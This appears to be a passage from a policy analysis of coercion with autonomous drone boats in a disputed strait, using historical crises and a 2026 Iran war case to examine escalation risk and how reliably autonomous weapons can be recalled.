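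The sample is large enough to make a big nuclear advantage unlikely, at least in the raw figures. Nuclear states made about 51 of the 210 threats, and ten of theirs succeeded. A simple 95% confidence interval puts their success rate between about 25 percentage points below that of other states and 1 point above it.

But the raw figures could be misleading, because governments choose when to make threats. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons has 100 disputes. Its opponents give way without being threatened in 25, and it makes threats in the other 75, of which 24 succeed, a success rate of 32%. If the same state had nuclear weapons, 60 opponents might give way without being threatened, leaving the 40 most stubborn. If 8 of those yielded to a threat, the success rate would be only 20%, although the state would have won 68 disputes instead of 49. Beardsley adds that stronger states may demand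 more, which also lowers their success rate.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) reached a more favourable conclusion. It started from brinkmanship theory and studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises. The state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, which Kroenig explained by its greater willingness to run risks. However, *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) reanalysed the data and called the finding "extremely unrobust", because reasonable changes in the coding or statistical model removed it.

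Kroenig and his critics are partly answering different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, while Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones. Neither measured what happens when a government deliberately raises the risk during a crisis. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that both camps drew unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies neglect how states select themselves into crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the results also conflict because different crises work by different logics.

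Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for the failures is more useful for judging the strait case than their averages are. They argue that a threat works better if the challenger could seize what is in dispute and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. Drone boats might meet both, since they could occupy the water and the government would lose no crews. But an opponent that left for those reasons would be yielding to ordinary military strength, and the threat would work as well with the boats in "ask before firing" mode.

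The roundtable also gives conditions under which nuclear coercion might succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann mention a coercer that has weak conventional forces and whose survival is at stake, and Reiter adds a demand to restore the status quo. Reiter's condition is hard to apply in a disputed strait, because both governments would claim to be restoring the status quo.

### The alert of October 1973

Explicit nuclear threats are rare. The roundtable counts 19, and according to a commentary from the Stimson Center, conclusions about brinkmanship "rest or fall on just a few key cases". One of the most disputed cases is from 1973, when the United States visibly raised the readiness of its forces and the Soviet Union then held back.

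On 24 October, during a war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone in the region if the United States would not join it. Nixon had gone to bed, and at about 11:30 that night Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other senior officials put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness. The Soviet Union never sent troops, and according to Lebow and Stein's *We all lost the Cold War*, many people have seen this as a victory for deterrence.

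*Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, a Soviet Foreign Ministry official's recollections in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a different view in Moscow. The official attended the Politburo's meeting the next morning, where the leaders knew about the alert but did not understand it. Brezhnev asked what it had to do with his letter, which he thought had proposed joint action. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to answer "mobilization with mobilization", and the defence minister wanted to call up at least 50,000 men. Brezhnev then suggested not responding at all, because he thought Nixon was too nervous and needed to cool down, and most of the others agreed.

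The official explained this restraint mainly by saying that the Soviet Union had not prepared to intervene. If so, there was no intervention for the alert to prevent. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study released by the Pentagon, judged the alert "both useless and irrelevant". The alert may even have increased the danger. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Lebow and Stein, notes that a large group in the Kremlin wanted to alert Soviet forces in reply.

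Some evidence suggests that Moscow was less passive than the official remembered twenty years later. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in an article summarised by Daily Alert, reported that Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider further measures, such as a naval force off Tel Aviv. At the meeting, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko argued against sending troops because it would mean confrontation with the United States. Shared risk is supposed to influence an opponent in this way, and Lebow and Stein conclude that fear of any nuclear use restrained both sides. But Gromyko could have made the same argument without an alert. Since Moscow would probably have held back anyway, its restraint is weak evidence that raising the risk worked.

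Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, expected the Americans to claim a victory. In a note about 25 October in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1973), he advised accepting an American proposal for joint observers while avoiding any impression that "we yielded under US pressure".

His concern suggests a problem for the drone boats. Announcing the setting publicly helps the opponent see it, but also makes giving way more humiliating. If publicity raised the second government's loss on yielding from 4 units to 7, the risk needed to make it yield would rise from 4% to 7%, while the first government would still accept at most 12%. The MPs' possible excuse, that nobody can bargain with a computer, might reduce the humiliation.

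The alert also provides rare evidence of how fast a government can decide. About eight and a half hours passed between the American order and the end of the Politburo meeting, and the Soviet leaders did not have to withdraw any ships.

### Waiting, matching and pulling back

Brezhnev chose to wait. In the strait, suppose the boats' looser mode will create a 6% risk of war if neither side backs down. Yielding costs the second government 4 units and war costs it 100. If s is the chance that the first government gives up before much of the danger has built up, waiting costs less than yielding when

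(1 − s) × 6 < 4, so s must be above one-third.

A target that fully believes the threat can therefore still wait if it doubts that the threatener will endure the danger for long. It could also try to increase s, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that target governments could publicly declare that they will not back down, although this adds another risk of escalation.

Andropov preferred matching. If the second government automated its own ships and this doubled the risk to 12%, matching would cost less than yielding only when

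(1 − s) × 12 < 4, so s must be above two-thirds.

Matching therefore has to make the first government much more likely to give up. It might, because 12% is the most that government would accept in the example, and an opponent willing to match has shown it is unlikely to yield. But if the first government had made the same calculation about its rival, both fleets would now be in automatic mode and neither side would be leaving.

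The second government might lose least by withdrawing only some of its forces. The boats can fire wrongly only at vessels they encounter, so withdrawing half the warships would roughly halve the encounters and cut the risk from 6% to 3%. The second government would then lose less by keeping the rest in place than by yielding completely, and it could keep its claim to the strait. Replacing crewed ships with uncrewed ones might have a similar effect, because a mistaken shot would be less likely to kill anyone.

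A defender of brinkmanship could fairly count a partial withdrawal as a partial success. The first government could then loosen its settings again, raising the risk back to 6%, to make the opponent withdraw a few more ships. But the opponent could also adjust the shared risk, and it could stop withdrawing once the danger no longer justified further concessions.

### An experiment with more than two settings

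Researchers could adapt the Estonia experiments to the strait. They would tell each respondent that intelligence had confirmed one of four settings: an officer approves each shot, the boats fire unless stopped, half the boats fire with nobody able to stop them, or all the boats do. A fifth group would face a tripwire, with boats that fire automatically but only within two kilometres. Half of each group would read a demand to come no closer, and the other half would read a demand to leave.

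Respondents would estimate the chance of war if their ships stayed and the chance if they complied. They would then choose whether to leave, wait, pull back some ships, automate their own or attack the boats. In a second part, the first government would loosen or tighten its setting over several rounds. The researchers could make the danger slightly more real by giving each pair of opposing players a cash bonus that both would lose if a random draw produced a war.

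The sample would have to be large. Suppose going from the tightest setting to the loosest raised the share willing to leave by nine percentage points, in three equal steps. About 1,700 people across the four settings would give an 80% chance of detecting the overall trend. Detecting each three-point step separately would take about 17,000. The House of Commons has only 650 members, so each legislator would have to judge several settings, as the 117 MPs did.

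The graded threat would pass the test if each loosening of the settings made respondents somewhat more willing to leave and raised the perceived danger of staying more than the perceived danger of complying. If only the tripwire made them comply, the boats would be better used for a fixed response. The sceptics would be right if looser settings frightened respondents but mostly led them to wait, automate their own ships or attack.

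## Could the setting be turned back down?

Suppose the threat works and the second government orders its warships out of the strait. The first government then has to make its drone boats safe again quickly, because in this example a leftover risk of 2% is enough to eliminate the workable range.

An officer can change one boat's mode in seconds, but lowering the danger from a whole fleet takes six steps.

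| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding | Leaders do not know that a unit is still dangerous, or disagree about whether the opponent has complied |
| Sending the order | The command ship has sunk, or the people who hold the codes are dead or unwilling |
| Arrival | Jamming, a broken antenna or deep water blocks the message |
| Compliance | The software rejects the order as a forgery, or a local commander ignores it |
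| Confirmation | A boat's reply goes missing, so nobody knows whether it has changed mode |
| The opponent noticing | The opponent cannot see the change, or takes it for a trick |

Fixing one of these failures can make another more likely. The software has to check each recall order, because otherwise an enemy could disarm the boats with a forged one, but a strict check will sometimes reject a real order. The last step could be especially hard if the second state's ships also rely on software, since RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding de-escalatory signals.

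### How many boats would miss a recall

Take a larger fleet of 500 boats, and suppose that each has a 98% chance of receiving and obeying a recall within a day. On average, 500 × 0.02 = 10 boats would still be in the looser mode. The chance that the order reached every boat would be

0.98^500 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 24,000.

To have a 90% chance of reaching all 500 boats, each boat's chance of missing the order would have to be below about 1 in 4,700. A smaller fleet is easier to recall. With forty boats, each with the original 98% chance of receiving the order, the chance of reaching them all is 45%.

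If each failure is independent of the others, repeating the order once would cut the average number of stragglers from 10 to 0.2. But a boat with a broken antenna will miss the second order too. Boats can also fail together. If there were a 2% chance that a dead satellite blocked the order to the whole fleet, the average would still be 10 stragglers, but the order would usually reach every boat and one time in fifty would reach none.

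Ten boats left in the looser mode would add little risk. If the whole fleet in that mode creates a 1% chance of war each day, ten boats create about 0.02% and would take about 50 days to add 1%. A shot fired after a settlement might look like treachery, but even if that doubled the chance of war per shot, the ten boats would still take about 25 days to add 1%. The first government could therefore offer a useful assurance even if it were almost certain that it had missed some boats, provided it found them within a week or two.

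### Submersibles that miss a ceasefire

That estimate is for boats that fire only by mistake. A weapon with orders to attack is far more dangerous, as one of Leys's scenarios shows.

In the scenario, fighting breaks out between the United States and China after an autonomous American aircraft fires on a Chinese air-defence radar. The United States sends a few stealthy autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but the news can't reach the submersibles. One of them sinks a Chinese cruiser during the negotiations. American officials admit they can't call off the submersibles until they rebuild their satellite network, and China breaks off the talks.

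If each of five submersibles had a 2% chance per day of finding and sinking a ship, the chance of at least one sinking during a two-week truce would be about 76%. Leys compares such weapons with the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting long after the Second World War because they did not know or accept that it was over. Those soldiers could do little harm, so Japan could still credibly promise peace.

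Discussing another scenario, Leys suggests that a government looking for a way out of a crisis could accept a claim that one of the rival's weapons had malfunctioned, even if it could not check the claim. That excuse would not help much here, because the submersible did what its orders required and the American explanation amounts to a warning that it may happen again.

### A lost spy plane and a frightened captain

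On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders could not call back an aircraft because they did not know it was in danger. Captain Charles Maultsby had taken off from Alaska in a U-2 spy plane to collect air samples near the North Pole, a routine way of monitoring Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he flew into Soviet airspace.

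The National Security Archive (2008), drawing on the journalist Michael Dobbs's research, reports that Soviet fighters tried to intercept the U-2 and that two American fighters with nuclear warheads took off to guide it home. The US Air Force was following the chase by listening to Soviet air-defence communications, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not hear about it until 1:41 p.m. He told President Kennedy four minutes later. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the plane had already left Soviet airspace when Kennedy remarked that "there is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word". Khrushchev wrote to him the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

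McNamara then recalled a second U-2 on a similar mission and cancelled the rest. The failure came at the first step, because nobody at the top had thought about the flights. The government with the drone boats could likewise tighten the boats' setting but forget a patrol elsewhere that was still following older orders.

On the same day, American ships used practice depth charges to signal to a Soviet submarine, B-59, that it should surface. Four days earlier, a State Department official had ordered that the signalling procedures be sent to the Soviet government, according to a National Security Archive chronology. An officer aboard B-59 recalled, at a conference described by the National Security Archive, that the charges felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel". The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

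When B-59 surfaced that night, American planes flew low overhead with searchlights and fired past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started, ordered an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the stairway delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky before the order reached the torpedo crew. The National Security Archive (2022) pieced this account together largely from submariners who did not witness the exchange. Arkhipov's public account avoided the question of nuclear weapons.

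The second government could misread a recall in the same way. If the drone boats suddenly turned and gathered around the command ship to receive new orders, they might appear to be preparing to attack. An automated ship on the other side would not panic as Savitsky did, but it would also have no one on board to prevent a mistaken attack, as Arkhipov did.

### Iran's orders to stop firing in 2026

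Recalling a whole force is harder if its units can fight without orders. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026).

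Iran's political leaders tried to limit the fighting a week later. On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised for attacks on neighbouring countries and said they should stop unless those countries attacked Iran. The Hitavada's *Iran rejects surrender demand President Pezeshkian apologises for strikes on neighbours* reported that the order had apparently gone out the previous day, hours before new attacks disrupted flights in Dubai. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) described this as a sign that the politicians did not fully command the armed forces.

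The Revolutionary Guards, who control the missiles, probably heard the order and either rejected it or decided that its exception applied. A lost message does not explain the March attacks well, because hours after the apology the Guards publicly reported striking an American air combat centre near Abu Dhabi (To Vima, 2026). Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argued that the strikes on Gulf states had been part of a plan from the first day, and that Iran had not lost control of its forces.

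The ceasefire of 7 April is better evidence of delay. State television broadcast the new supreme leader's order to all units to stop firing, as Parul (2026) reported in *US Israel Iran Ceasefire Latest Update*, but missile alerts continued in Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported that Iran had said the news would take time to reach its units, and noted that Iran had decentralised its command to make its forces harder to disable. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026) thought missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers, because an enemy could intercept radio and mobile phone calls.

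Iran fired 155 missiles and drones on 8 April, the first day of the truce, and 14 drones the next day, according to *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, an update from the American think tank JINSA (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026). Its totals imply a wartime average of about 185 a day, so Iran fired almost as much on the first day of the truce as on an ordinary day of the war. This is consistent with a recall order that took about a day to reach Iran's forces.

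But Cicurel and colleagues think Iran probably also let some of the fire continue in order to influence the talks. Israel kept striking Iran for a short time, so some launches may have been retaliation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Iranian fire stopped for a while before hostilities seemed to restart, which one would not expect if the order to halt were just spreading slowly. Devolved authority probably delayed the halt, but the public evidence can't show by how much. People controlled these launches, so the delay came from the command structure and not from AI.

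Sea mines may have been harder to turn off than the missile crews. The truce depended on Iran reopening the Strait of Hormuz, but American officials told The New York Times that Iran could not find all the mines it had laid there and that currents might have moved some of them, according to *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Chihi, 2026). Iran had denied in March that it had laid any (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Only nine ships passed through in roughly the first day and a half of the truce, compared with about 140 a day before the war. Mines were only part of the reason, because Iran also wanted to control the traffic and charge tolls. But if the American account is right, the mines gave Iran leverage during the war and then made it harder for Iran to reopen the strait.

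### Reasons to stay in the looser mode

A government that could recall every boat might still not want to, partly to keep its fleet protected. If full autonomy makes a fleet's defences more effective, as it did in the Hoover Institution's wargame, switching it off would remove that benefit while the rival's ships are still nearby. The government could limit this loss by keeping automatic defence against incoming missiles and tightening only the rule for firing at ships, which creates most of the danger.

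The government would also lose leverage. If the looser mode made the warships leave, the tighter one might encourage them to return. After the April truce, the United States stopped attacking Iran but kept the threat in place. President Trump announced that American forces would stay around Iran until it had fully complied with an agreement. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that they were ready to restart "at a moment's notice", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*.

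If both sides have loosened their settings, each may also fear that if it tightens first, the other won't follow. Suppose the risk of war is 6% with both fleets in the looser mode, 3% if one side tightens and 1% if both do. Each side loses 100 units if war breaks out. A side that tightens alone also loses *v* units because its ships are more exposed, and the side that stays loose gains *a* units of military advantage.

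- If the rival stays loose, tightening pays when 3 + v < 6, so v must be below 3.
- If the rival tightens, tightening pays when 1 < 3 − a, so a must be below 2.

If v is 4 and a is 1, each side would tighten only if it expected the other to do the same, so a mediator or an agreed timetable could solve the problem. If a is 3 instead, each side would stay loose whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both tightened. Tightening in small, alternating steps might help, because each step would expose fewer ships.

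In a long crisis, a navy may also come to depend on the looser mode. Suppose it needs only two officers to supervise forty boats that fire unless stopped, but twenty to supervise them properly if they must ask before firing. If the navy has moved the other eighteen elsewhere, it can still change the setting in seconds, but it will have too few officers to provide the human judgement that made the tighter mode safer. In a study of nuclear stability, Horowitz and colleagues warned that automated systems could narrow leaders' options and make escalation harder to manage.

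### Commitment against assurance

A setting that its owner can easily reverse commits the owner to very little, so the second government can keep its ships where they are and wait for the first to back down. But if the first government makes the setting impossible to reverse, the second has no reason to withdraw them, because the boats will be just as dangerous if it does.

If a recall takes a few days, the owner cannot back out at once but can still end the danger eventually. However, the opponent also bears the risk during those days, even if it yields immediately. At a hazard rate of 1% a day, a three-day recall commits the owner to a 3% risk, but an opponent that yields faces the same 3%, which is too much for the threat to work.

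Danger that the owner can't take back may still show determination, as Fearon's sunk costs do, because a government that cared less about the strait might not accept it. In this example, though, the first government could bear only about one day of it.

A tripwire avoids the conflict, because the owner can give up the power to cancel a shot and the opponent can still stay safe by not crossing the line.

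A graded threat can avoid the conflict in another way, by relying on the owner's interests instead of a commitment. As in Schwarz and Sonin's model, the opponent may believe the danger will continue if another day of it is worth the risk to the owner. Once the opponent complies, the owner should want to stop, because it shares the risk. The assurance is therefore believable as long as the owner's fear of war outweighs the reasons for staying in the looser mode.

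### Permissions that expire

The first government could also make the looser mode temporary by default. Each boat would go back to "ask before firing" at noon every day unless it had received a coded renewal. The risk would then fall if a renewal was lost, or if the government was too divided or distracted to send one.

Mines provide a precedent. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. The 1996 version of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. If 500 weapons just met that standard, there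 would be a 61% chance that none still worked, compared with 1 in 24,000 for the one-day recall. Four months is far too long for a crisis, but software can use a much shorter timer.

The timer limits the leftover risk. At 1% a day, permission that lasts one day leaves at most a 1% risk after the opponent yields, even if no recall order arrives. To keep any workable range, the permission has to expire in less than two days.

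This safeguard leaves the boats vulnerable to jamming. If the second government blocks the renewals, the boats return to a mode in which they must ask before firing, but the jamming also stops them from asking. The second government could therefore disarm them in less than two days without conceding anything. Leys expects capable opponents to attack communications early in a conflict, and notes that the United States is developing autonomous weapons partly so that they can keep working when this happens.

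Ordinary failures would weaken the fleet too. If each daily renewal reached 98% of the boats, and any boat that missed one stayed in the tighter mode, about 33 of the forty would still be in the looser mode after ten days. With equally reliable hourly renewals, only about 25 would still be in the looser mode after one day.

Iran's experience shows why a government might refuse such a timer. Iran had decentralised its command so that its missile units could keep firing if its leaders were killed. If those units' general instructions had expired every day, the airstrikes that killed Iran's leaders might also have stopped the missile launches.

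Boats whose permission had lapsed could keep their automatic missile defences and head for port. Jamming would then deprive the first government of its leverage, but not of its boats. A government might accept that loss if it had loosened the setting mainly to frighten its rival, but probably not if it was counting on the boats to win a battle.

### Recall drills

Navies could run drills to measure how well a recall works. In each drill, an exercise director would choose a random moment to order 500 boats, most of them simulated, back to "ask before firing". The director would record when each boat received the order, changed mode and confirmed the change. Some drills would include jamming, destroyed relays and forged orders. A friendly navy playing the opponent would report when it noticed the change.

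If the boats failed independently, about 29 drills without a miss would show with 95% confidence that each boat's chance of missing the order was below 1 in 4,700. Shared failures are harder to rule out because each drill counts as only one trial for them. Showing with the same confidence that they affect fewer than one recall in 20 would take 59 drills without a shared failure.

In the strait example, the graded threat would pass if the risk remaining after the opponent decided to yield stayed well below 2%, even under jamming. Otherwise, a tripwire would be the better use of the boats, provided they reliably held fire when the opponent stayed behind the line.

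A wargame could test whether leaders would give the order to tighten the setting, which drills can't show. The opponent would withdraw halfway through, and researchers would record whether the team that had loosened its setting tightened it again and how long it waited. For the historical case, if Iranian military records show when each unit learned of the April truce and when it last fired, researchers could distinguish the units that had not heard of the truce from those that knew and kept firing.
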